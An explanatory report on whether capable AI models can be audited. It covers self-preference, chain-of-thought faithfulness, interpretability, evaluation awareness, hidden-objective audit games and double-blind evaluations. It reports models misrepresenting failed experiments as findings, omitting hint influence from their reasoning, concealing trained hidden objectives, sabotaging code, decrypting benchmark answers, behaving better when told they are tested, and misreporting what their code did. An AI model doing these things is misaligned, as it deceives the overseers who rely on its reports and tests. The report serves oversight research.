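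One of the mistakes came from an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The reported number came from a real experiment, and a reader could discover the mistake only by examining how the experiment worked. Another Epoch test asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best reached 15% of the human technique's gain. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) concludes, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise."

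Epoch repeated the work test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so a manager who asked a model to pick the best version could end up with a worse one.

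Researchers have long documented this kind of bias. In *AI AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models choose between products or academic papers, some described by people and others by models. The models tended to pick those with machine-written descriptions. Those descriptions may have been better, but *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgements even after researchers accounted for quality. Models may favour familiar text, or they may favour a certain style and therefore also write in it. As described earlier, self-preference is among the few weaknesses that have grown in newer models.

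*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished research by AI models and by well-paid experts. An AI judge preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. That result alone could reflect self-preference, but former journal editors who did not know who had written each review mostly agreed. Capable models can therefore be useful reviewers, but preferring a review doesn't prove that its criticisms are correct, and the invented flaws in the physics study show that a specific criticism can be wrong.

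### When models make the same mistakes

Using several models as reviewers helps only if they miss different errors. If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them. If they all miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

Accurate models agree more often simply because they are right, so only agreement beyond what their accuracy predicts suggests shared errors. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would, by chance alone, choose the same wrong option on about 1.3% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure that corrects for accuracy. It found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

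In Yeadon's physics study, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its own solutions, and Claude Fable 5 checked those of Claude Opus 4.7. Neither was significantly better or worse at catching errors by its own family than errors by others. However, the study had so few solutions that it could have detected only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Until larger tests settle the question, agreement among several leading models is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

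### Training models to be easier to check

Developers can also reward answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder to follow. They then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model learned to act as both a "helpful" prover, rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The team repeated these steps so that the verifier could learn from the sneaky prover's solutions in each round.

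As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used the small model rather than people. They also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions. Skill at making correct arguments clear can also make false ones convincing, so the benefit depends on the model being helpful. The readable solutions were also somewhat less accurate than those produced by training for correctness alone.

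Formal proof avoids the second problem, because a persuasive style has no effect on Lean's kernel. Anthropic reports that it has had many of Claude's recent mathematical results formalised alongside the ordinary proofs, and that Claude seems to use the partial formal proofs to test its own ideas. The company expects it to become common to publish both a formal proof for computers to check and an ordinary proof for people to understand.

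### Do the cited sources support the answer?

For everyday questions, a citation is the nearest thing to a checkable proof, because a reader can check whether the source exists and supports the claim. Queen and Zou found in repeated tests that recent models rarely invent references when given prompts that once produced many fake ones.

Models do worse on the second check, whether the cited sources support the answer. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50% to 90% of the answers from the models they tested were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

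More capable models have not eliminated these errors. For *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and continued each conversation over several turns. Models had to cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge retrieved the full sources, including PDFs, and checked the claims against them. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its claims failed the check, compared with about 60% without search. Even with search, the cited source often did not support the claim.

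The best models of late 2026 are about a year newer than Opus 4.5 and may do better. But so far, models have improved most at avoiding invented references, which are the easiest errors to catch because a quick search exposes them. They have improved less at avoiding citations of real sources that don't support the claim, which a reader can only catch by reading the source.

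## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Written reasoning often shows part of how a model reached its answer, and it is most revealing on problems the model can't solve without writing out the steps. But it can leave out things that changed the answer, and neither a larger model nor longer reasoning reliably fixes this.

### Faithful and informative reasoning

The physics study above tested whether a written argument was sound. An auditor also wants to know whether the argument is the real reason for the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) explains that people can see an AI system's output but often can't understand the internal process behind it. Written reasoning seems to offer a way to understand that process, because it is mostly in ordinary language and comes before the answer.

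Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model rejects a job applicant because of their postcode but writes that they lack experience. The reasoning is unfaithful, even if the applicant does lack experience.

Reasoning is informative if it helps a reader predict or detect a model's behaviour, a property researchers usually call monitorability. Unfaithful reasoning can still be informative. If a shopping assistant mentions free delivery only when it is about to recommend one particular shop, a reader can predict the recommendation even if delivery didn't influence it. Faithful reasoning is not informative to a reader who can't follow it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence of faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or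 vice versa.

### Cutting the reasoning short or altering it

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice tests. They cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, and they also inserted a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% and chose a different option.

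The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over the different places where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Changed by cutting (%) | Changed by a mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
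| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The reasoning strongly affected the model's answers in algebra but hardly affected them in easy science, where the model could answer nearly all the questions correctly without it. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, so a model can rely on its reasoning without benefiting much from it.

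Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This did not improve accuracy, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. Accuracy changed little when another model reworded the reasoning, so the benefit did not seem to depend on information hidden in the exact phrasing.

### Why larger models relied less on their reasoning

To test the effect of model size, researchers compared answers with and without written reasoning from models of 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the largest model's. On addition problems, reasoning changed the answer less often for larger models and for easier sums.

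This is probably because a model that can answer a question directly needs reasoning less. It may still write some, but the text then has little influence on the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found a similar pattern in versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason. Researchers could generally predict a larger version's final answers to MMLU questions more accurately from its internal activity early in its reasoning, although results were similar for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

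But the measure used for the size comparison depends heavily on accuracy. If a model is right on 95% of questions both with and without reasoning, its two answers must agree on at least 90% of them. The model will then look unfaithful regardless of how much the reasoning affected its answers.

Small models can also look unfaithful for an unrelated reason. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, corrected for such habits by shuffling the options:

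$$\text{normalised unfaithfulness}=\frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without reasoning}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same after shuffling}}$$

The model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A capable model whose answers agree 90% of the time, but which changes letters to keep the same answer when the four options are reordered, scores about 0.9/0.25 = 3.6. After this correction, small models looked much less unfaithful relative to large ones. Accuracy also accounted for 74% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% before. Larger Llama 2 models still scored as less faithful than smaller ones. However, Bentham and colleagues doubt that a measure so closely tied to accuracy is a valid test of faithfulness.

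### Planting a hint

Another test is whether the reasoning mentions something known to have influenced the answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint as a factor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 study, which used six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Rewarding models for right answers modestly increased how often they mentioned hints, but the improvement levelled off.

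Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the suggested answer. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The table shows the three models that typically wrote the most reasoning and the three that wrote the least. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

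| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Accuracy without hints (%) | Median reasoning (tokens) | Hint admitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 67.7 | 3,818 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 | 73.3 | 3,290 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 84.6 | 2,888 | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | 71.8 | 993 | 39.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 | 85.0 | 951 | 84.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 86.8 | 827 | 73.1 |

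The three long reasoners admitted hints 69% of the time on average and the three short ones 66%, so length made little difference. Size also made little difference, accounting for only 7% of the variation between models. Accuracy without hints was a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.69 with the rate of admission in Young's figures. With only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, but there is no sign here that more capable models admit hints less often.

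The rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 admitted hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The grading also matters. A second grading method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, found admissions in 82.6% of all cases. For the professor hint, Claude's grading gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%, because the search counted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's view, while Claude looked for signs that the answer depended on it. Some switches may also have been random, since Young ran each question only once without a hint. A model that changed its answer by chance would seem to be hiding the hint's influence.

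Models acknowledged a hint's influence least often, in 35.5% of cases, when the hint appealed to consistency by telling them that they had chosen an answer in an earlier conversation. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key.

Models that admitted using the hint in their reasoning usually didn't say so in their final answer. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who sees only the answer would miss most of these admissions, and outsiders can't see the full reasoning of many commercial models. OpenAI provided at most a summary of the reasoning for its models tested in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), and the summary was empty in 7% to 50% of cases, depending on the prompt.

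### How much a reader learns

To show that reasoning is informative, researchers need to compare a reader who has it with one who doesn't. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a language model read the reasoning and had to identify which answers a planted expert opinion had changed. It was correct on a small set of cases, but a simple rule based only on the final answers was also correct, so the reasoning may have added nothing.

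Even complete reasoning may not help a reader who can't judge it well. The same team had models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters analyse code for security flaws. Three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, with access to the code, the reasoning and the official answer. The graders agreed with human experts on 42% of the smallest model's analyses, less than the 53% they would have reached by calling every analysis correct. They also fell below this baseline for the two larger models.

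*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks on which leading models and human reviewers often did no better than chance at working out a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The researchers deliberately chose cases where reading the reasoning fails, so the results don't show how common such cases are.

The value of a model's written reasoning depends on who reads it. Yeadon and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Algaba and others that measured how much this reasoning helps a reader predict whether an answer is right. The benefit varied substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the original question. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning makes it harder for weak models to oversee stronger ones. It proposes testing legibility by giving a weaker model part of a stronger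 model's reasoning and checking whether the weaker model can finish the problem.

MonitorBench, a broader benchmark by Wang and colleagues, found that more capable models' reasoning was generally less informative, according to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026). This conflicts with the correlation in Young's figures, but Wang's team and Young used different tasks and models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had already found contradictory results on model size and faithfulness, and suggested that differences in methods and models might explain them.

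More reinforcement learning has no consistent effect either. Earlier work reported that reasoning becomes more informative early in training on problems with checkable answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that this depended strongly on the training data, and that models that got better at solving problems did not necessarily reason more transparently. Where reasoning did become more informative, the main causes were less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not greater reliance on the written steps.

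Training can also make reasoning less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that this can happen when the reward does not match what developers want. Developers can instead reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the reward depends on two checks. One uses only the answer to test whether a planted influence had its intended effect, and the other uses only the reasoning to test whether the model cites that influence.

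Outsiders can't easily follow these trends in the leading models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish four indicators, covering the quality of the reasoning and how well monitoring works. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one of the four.

### When a model has to write the steps down

Written reasoning is likely to be most informative on hard problems. A standard language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out internally. To do a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this limit as the length of the longest computation a model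 can do without readable intermediate steps, and calculate upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models.

Xin tested the argument with a puzzle in which the model tracks a series of swaps among four letters in four boxes, writing the full arrangement after each swap. Suppose the order is B A C D, and Xin changes the model's text to D A C B. The next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that relies on the text will write D A B C, while one that tracks the letters internally will write B A D C. The table shows the results for Qwen3 models after post-training. The last column covers only problems where the model's own steps were correct before the change, so that a small model's mistakes aren't counted as a lack of reliance on the text.

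| Qwen3 size (billion parameters) | Accuracy without written steps, four or more swaps (%) | Followed the changed step (%) | Followed it, own steps right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 18 | 44 |
| 1.7 | 5 | 85 | 86 |
| 4 | 5 | 91 | 91 |
| 8 | 5 | 94 | 94 |
| 14 | 4 | 100 | 100 |

None of these models could solve the longer puzzles without written reasoning, where guessing among the 24 possible arrangements would be right about 4% of the time. The larger models relied almost completely on what they wrote. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models showed the same trend, and from 4 billion parameters up, base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 differed little. This reliance makes the text a good record for an auditor, but one wrong line usually makes the answer wrong. After such an error, no model returned to the correct arrangement more than 6% of the time.

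These results are compatible with Lanham's, because larger models rely less on written reasoning when they can answer without it and more when they can't. However, Xin's experiment only tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its prompt also specified exactly what to write, so the experiment doesn't show that models write down everything they use without such instructions.

As models improve, they can also solve more problems without writing out their steps. On puzzles with only two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% for the largest. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) likewise predicts that the best length of reasoning for a given task shrinks as models become more capable. A task that requires written steps today may not require them in a few years, though harder tasks still will.

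Models can make some important decisions without long reasoning. Choosing the professor's answer takes a single step, so a model doesn't have to write it down. This helps explain why models can depend on their written steps in Xin's puzzle and still fail to mention hints. Yeadon and colleagues report the same pattern in MonitorBench, where written reasoning was less informative when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps along the way. An auditor can therefore trust written reasoning more as a record of a long calculation or plan than as an account of why a model favoured one option over another.

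Even for long calculations, the argument holds only for models built like today's. Redwood Research (2026) warns that new designs could quickly make reasoning much harder to monitor by letting models do long computations internally or exchange information with each other in a form people can't read.

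## Are more capable models easier for outsiders to audit?

Greater capability has not made AI models easier for outsiders to audit. Researchers can explain only a small part of what happens inside a leading model, and newer models recognise more often that someone is testing them. How much auditors can find out depends heavily on what the developer lets them see. But capable models can also do some of the auditing.

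### What interpretability tools extract

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer, so auditors also look for evidence inside the model. For each token it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. The numbers come without labels, so researchers use interpretability tools to work out what they represent and how the model uses them.

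The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations on two groups of prompts, such as tests and ordinary requests, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. If the sum also separates new prompts, the activations contain information about the difference. The model may not use that information, so a probe alone can't explain its behaviour.

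A sparse autoencoder can find patterns that researchers did not think to look for. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few patterns from a large set. Researchers read the passages where a pattern appears and label it, for example as "errors in code".

To explain how a model does a task, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of parts that can do the task without the rest. They remove parts until only those needed for the task remain. Then they restore the full model and disable only the circuit. If the model now does badly at the task, the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

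### Size and readability

An early study of nine image-recognition models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023), found no sign that larger models are easier to interpret. People looked at images that strongly activated one unit of a network, then judged which new images would do the same. They did no better on larger models or on models trained on more images, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones.

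OpenAI has since tried building language models that are designed to be readable. In an ordinary dense model, one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well. In one task, the model has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One part of the circuit detects a quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part copies that kind to the end of the string.

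Forcing more of a model's weights to zero makes it easier to read but less capable, and sparse models need far more computing power than dense ones of equal ability. Making sparse models larger eases the trade-off, but OpenAI's team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, fewer than GPT-1's 117 million parameters.

A model's design seems to affect its readability more than its size does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found separate explanations for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in Pythia-70m, a dense model with only 70 million parameters. OpenAI's team also trained sparse models jointly with existing dense ones, using simple translations between their activations. This might eventually let researchers study parts of an ordinary model through a readable one.

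Existing explanations cover little of what happens inside the models people use. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their method of tracing a model's internal steps gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even those explanations captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There seems to be no comparable published figure for the leading models of late 2026. An auditor can still use a partial explanation to show that something is present, such as an internal representation that the model is being tested, but finding nothing in the readable part is weak evidence about the rest.

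### How often models recognise tests

Auditors usually test a model to learn how it behaves, which assumes that it acts the same way in tests as in use. This assumption can fail if the model can distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness.

Studies disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it follows a power law across four model families, so that each doubling in size multiplies awareness by about the same factor. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes in each family, and found no such general law. Within a family, awareness sometimes rose and then fell as size increased, and sometimes declined. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families,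 the layer where a probe could best detect awareness moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones. Probing the same layer in every model could therefore make a change in location look like a change in strength.

The probes are imperfect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (chance is 0.5). But a probe may only be detecting that test questions look different. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that, among models with under 14 billion parameters, larger ones rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Evaluators can change a question's layout more easily than they can make an invented situation convincing.

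Recognising tests has become more common among the leading models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether recognising the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

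A capable model can also make more use of knowing that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp is meant to measure how well a model finds obscure information on the web, and a score obtained this way doesn't measure that.

### What recognition does to a test result

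Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $r_{\text{use}}$ when it takes a situation to be real and $r_{\text{test}}$ when it takes it to be a test, and it recognises a share $a$ of the tests. If recognition is equally likely in every test, the evaluator will measure

$$\text{measured rate} = a\,r_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,r_{\text{use}}$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 30% of the time in ordinary use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but 10% of the time in tests it recognises. If it recognises 40% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14%. The successor appears to misbehave about a third less often, although users will see no difference.

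This matters only if the two rates differ, and until recently they may not have differed much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, an added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line barely changed how often Fable 5.1 took the shortcut (57% without it and 53% with it), but it reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The result is tentative because it comes from one environment and a few days' work. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1, so some of its improvement may be real.

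Evaluators can respond by making tests more like real work, or by running each test with and without a statement that it is a test and reporting the difference. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also alter the activations associated with being tested, a technique called steering. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* combined steering with prompt edits on 200 prompts that small models readily recognised as tests, and changed the models' behaviour in about 71% of cases. However, a steered model differs somewhat from the one people use, and evaluators who can only send prompts cannot steer it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

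### What an auditor gains from access

With the most basic access, an auditor can send a model prompts and read its replies. An auditor with the weights can also examine activations, and one with training records can look for the causes of a behaviour.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which teams had different levels of access. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. They taught it about systematic errors in reward models, the programs that often score a language model's replies during post-training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It went on to exploit others that the training had never rewarded. VentureBeat reports that the researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective when asked about it directly.

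Four other teams, which did not know how the model had been trained, then investigated it. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find the objective.

The exercise involved only four teams and one model, so it is weak evidence about how much access helps. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents about the errors the model exploited, which gave the other teams something to search for, and an objective that arose by accident might not leave such evidence. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the model and its datasets so that others can test their methods on it.

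Anthropic has also used planted faults to test its own audits. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or making harmful changes to code. They generally did this only during internal use, but they were not trained to hide it. Catching such models is a minimum standard, because a model that deliberately evaded an audit would be harder to detect.

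Outsiders rarely get the access that the three successful teams had, and greater capability gives developers more reason to restrict it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly. An outsider who tests Fable is testing the model and its safeguards together, and can't easily tell what the model would do if the safeguards failed. Even METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's evidence on AI research, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

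### A test that neither side can see

Developers protect their weights because anyone who copied them could run the model. Evaluators also need to protect their test questions, since a developer that sees them may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Normally, one side has to trust the other with its secret.

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid this choice. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model by outside organisations, including the evaluation institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see their prompts. OpenMined, the non-profit whose PySyft software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that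 Google could not see the model's responses either.

The two sides use a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that the machine's operator can't read. The enclave also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure in which each side sends its data only if this fingerprint matches that of the software it agreed to. The code runs only after both sides approve it. AVERI used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and its own staff decrypted and graded the responses.

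If the protection works, it removes the suspicion that the developer saw the questions before the test and keeps them secret for the next one. But the pilot did not fully achieve this. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, the company under evaluation, and Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

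The pilot also leaves other doubts. A model may recognise a secret test from its content. The evaluators could not see the weights, so they had to trust Google that this was the model its customers use. They also learnt only how the model responded to their prompts, as did the unsuccessful team in Anthropic's exercise. Trask and colleagues report that computing costs, to which the enclave adds less than 5%, were not the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review took more effort. The leading models are also much larger than Flash Lite and would need many connected enclaves.

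### The White House Accord

These arrangements depend on developers' cooperation, which six companies have now promised in part. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for internal controls on leading models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and oversight by an independent board committee.

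The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies have since accepted:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
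| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should prevent models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents.

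The public may not learn much from a company hiring an auditor by New Year's Eve. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection still holds. The commitments as reported also don't specify whether an auditor will see weights and training records or only query the model. Anthropic's exercise suggests that this difference in access could determine whether an audit finds a concealed problem.

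### Models as auditors

Developers are releasing models faster than human auditors can examine them thoroughly, so they increasingly use AI to audit them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built an AI agent to play the hidden-objective game by itself. It found the objective in 13% of investigations. When another program combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

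Researchers can measure how reliable an audit method is by having an agent play the same game repeatedly, which a human team can't do once it has learnt the answer. A failed investigation also matters less because the agent can try again. If investigations were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten of them would include at least one success 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But someone would still have to pick out the correct report from the wrong ones, which is harder when nobody knows what the model is hiding or whether it is hiding anything.

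These figures come from 2025 models, and stronger ones may do better. Researchers are also training models to explain internals directly. Anthropic describes language models that answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language, and it has tested them on uncovering bad behaviour introduced by further training. Such answers need checking against other evidence, since a fluent explanation can be wrong. An AI auditor may also have the same blind spots as the model it examines, because more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes.

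Even so, an automated check can catch what a hurried person would miss. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, automated graders flagged some of its solutions as cheating. Peralice skimmed the flagged runs and suspected the graders were wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The model had reported using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did.

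## What does a user need to know before relying on a model?

A user needs to know how likely the model is to be right on their task, and whether that is good enough given the consequences of a mistake. Estimating that likelihood takes information about both the system and the particular answer. Without this information, people tend to judge an answer by how it sounds, and adding confidence scores or citations has only partly helped.

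### When to act on an answer

Suppose an accounting firm asks a model whether each of a client's expenses is tax-deductible. Compared with doing the work by hand, a right answer gains the firm $B$ and a wrong one loses it $L$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, acting on it unchecked has an expected value of $pB-(1-p)L$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{B+L}$$

The same model can be accurate enough for one user and not for another, because mistakes can cost them different amounts. If a right answer saves £10 of an accountant's time and a wrong one costs £190 in penalties and corrections, the model must be right 95% of the time (190/200) for the user to break even. If a mistake cost only £10, the threshold would be 50%.

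The firm can also check answers. Suppose an accountant can find out whether an answer is right at a cost of $C$, and the firm uses only the right ones. The expected value per answer is then $pB-C$. Checking is better than ignoring the model when $p$ is above $C/B$, and better than acting unchecked when $p$ is below $1-C/L$. If a check costs £2, checking is the best of the three options when $p$ is between 20% and 98.9%.

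| Chance of being right (%) | Act unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −£170.00 | −£1.00 | Ignore the model |
| 60 | −£70.00 | £4.00 | Check |
| 97 | £4.00 | £7.70 | Check |
| 99.5 | £9.00 | £7.95 | Act unchecked |

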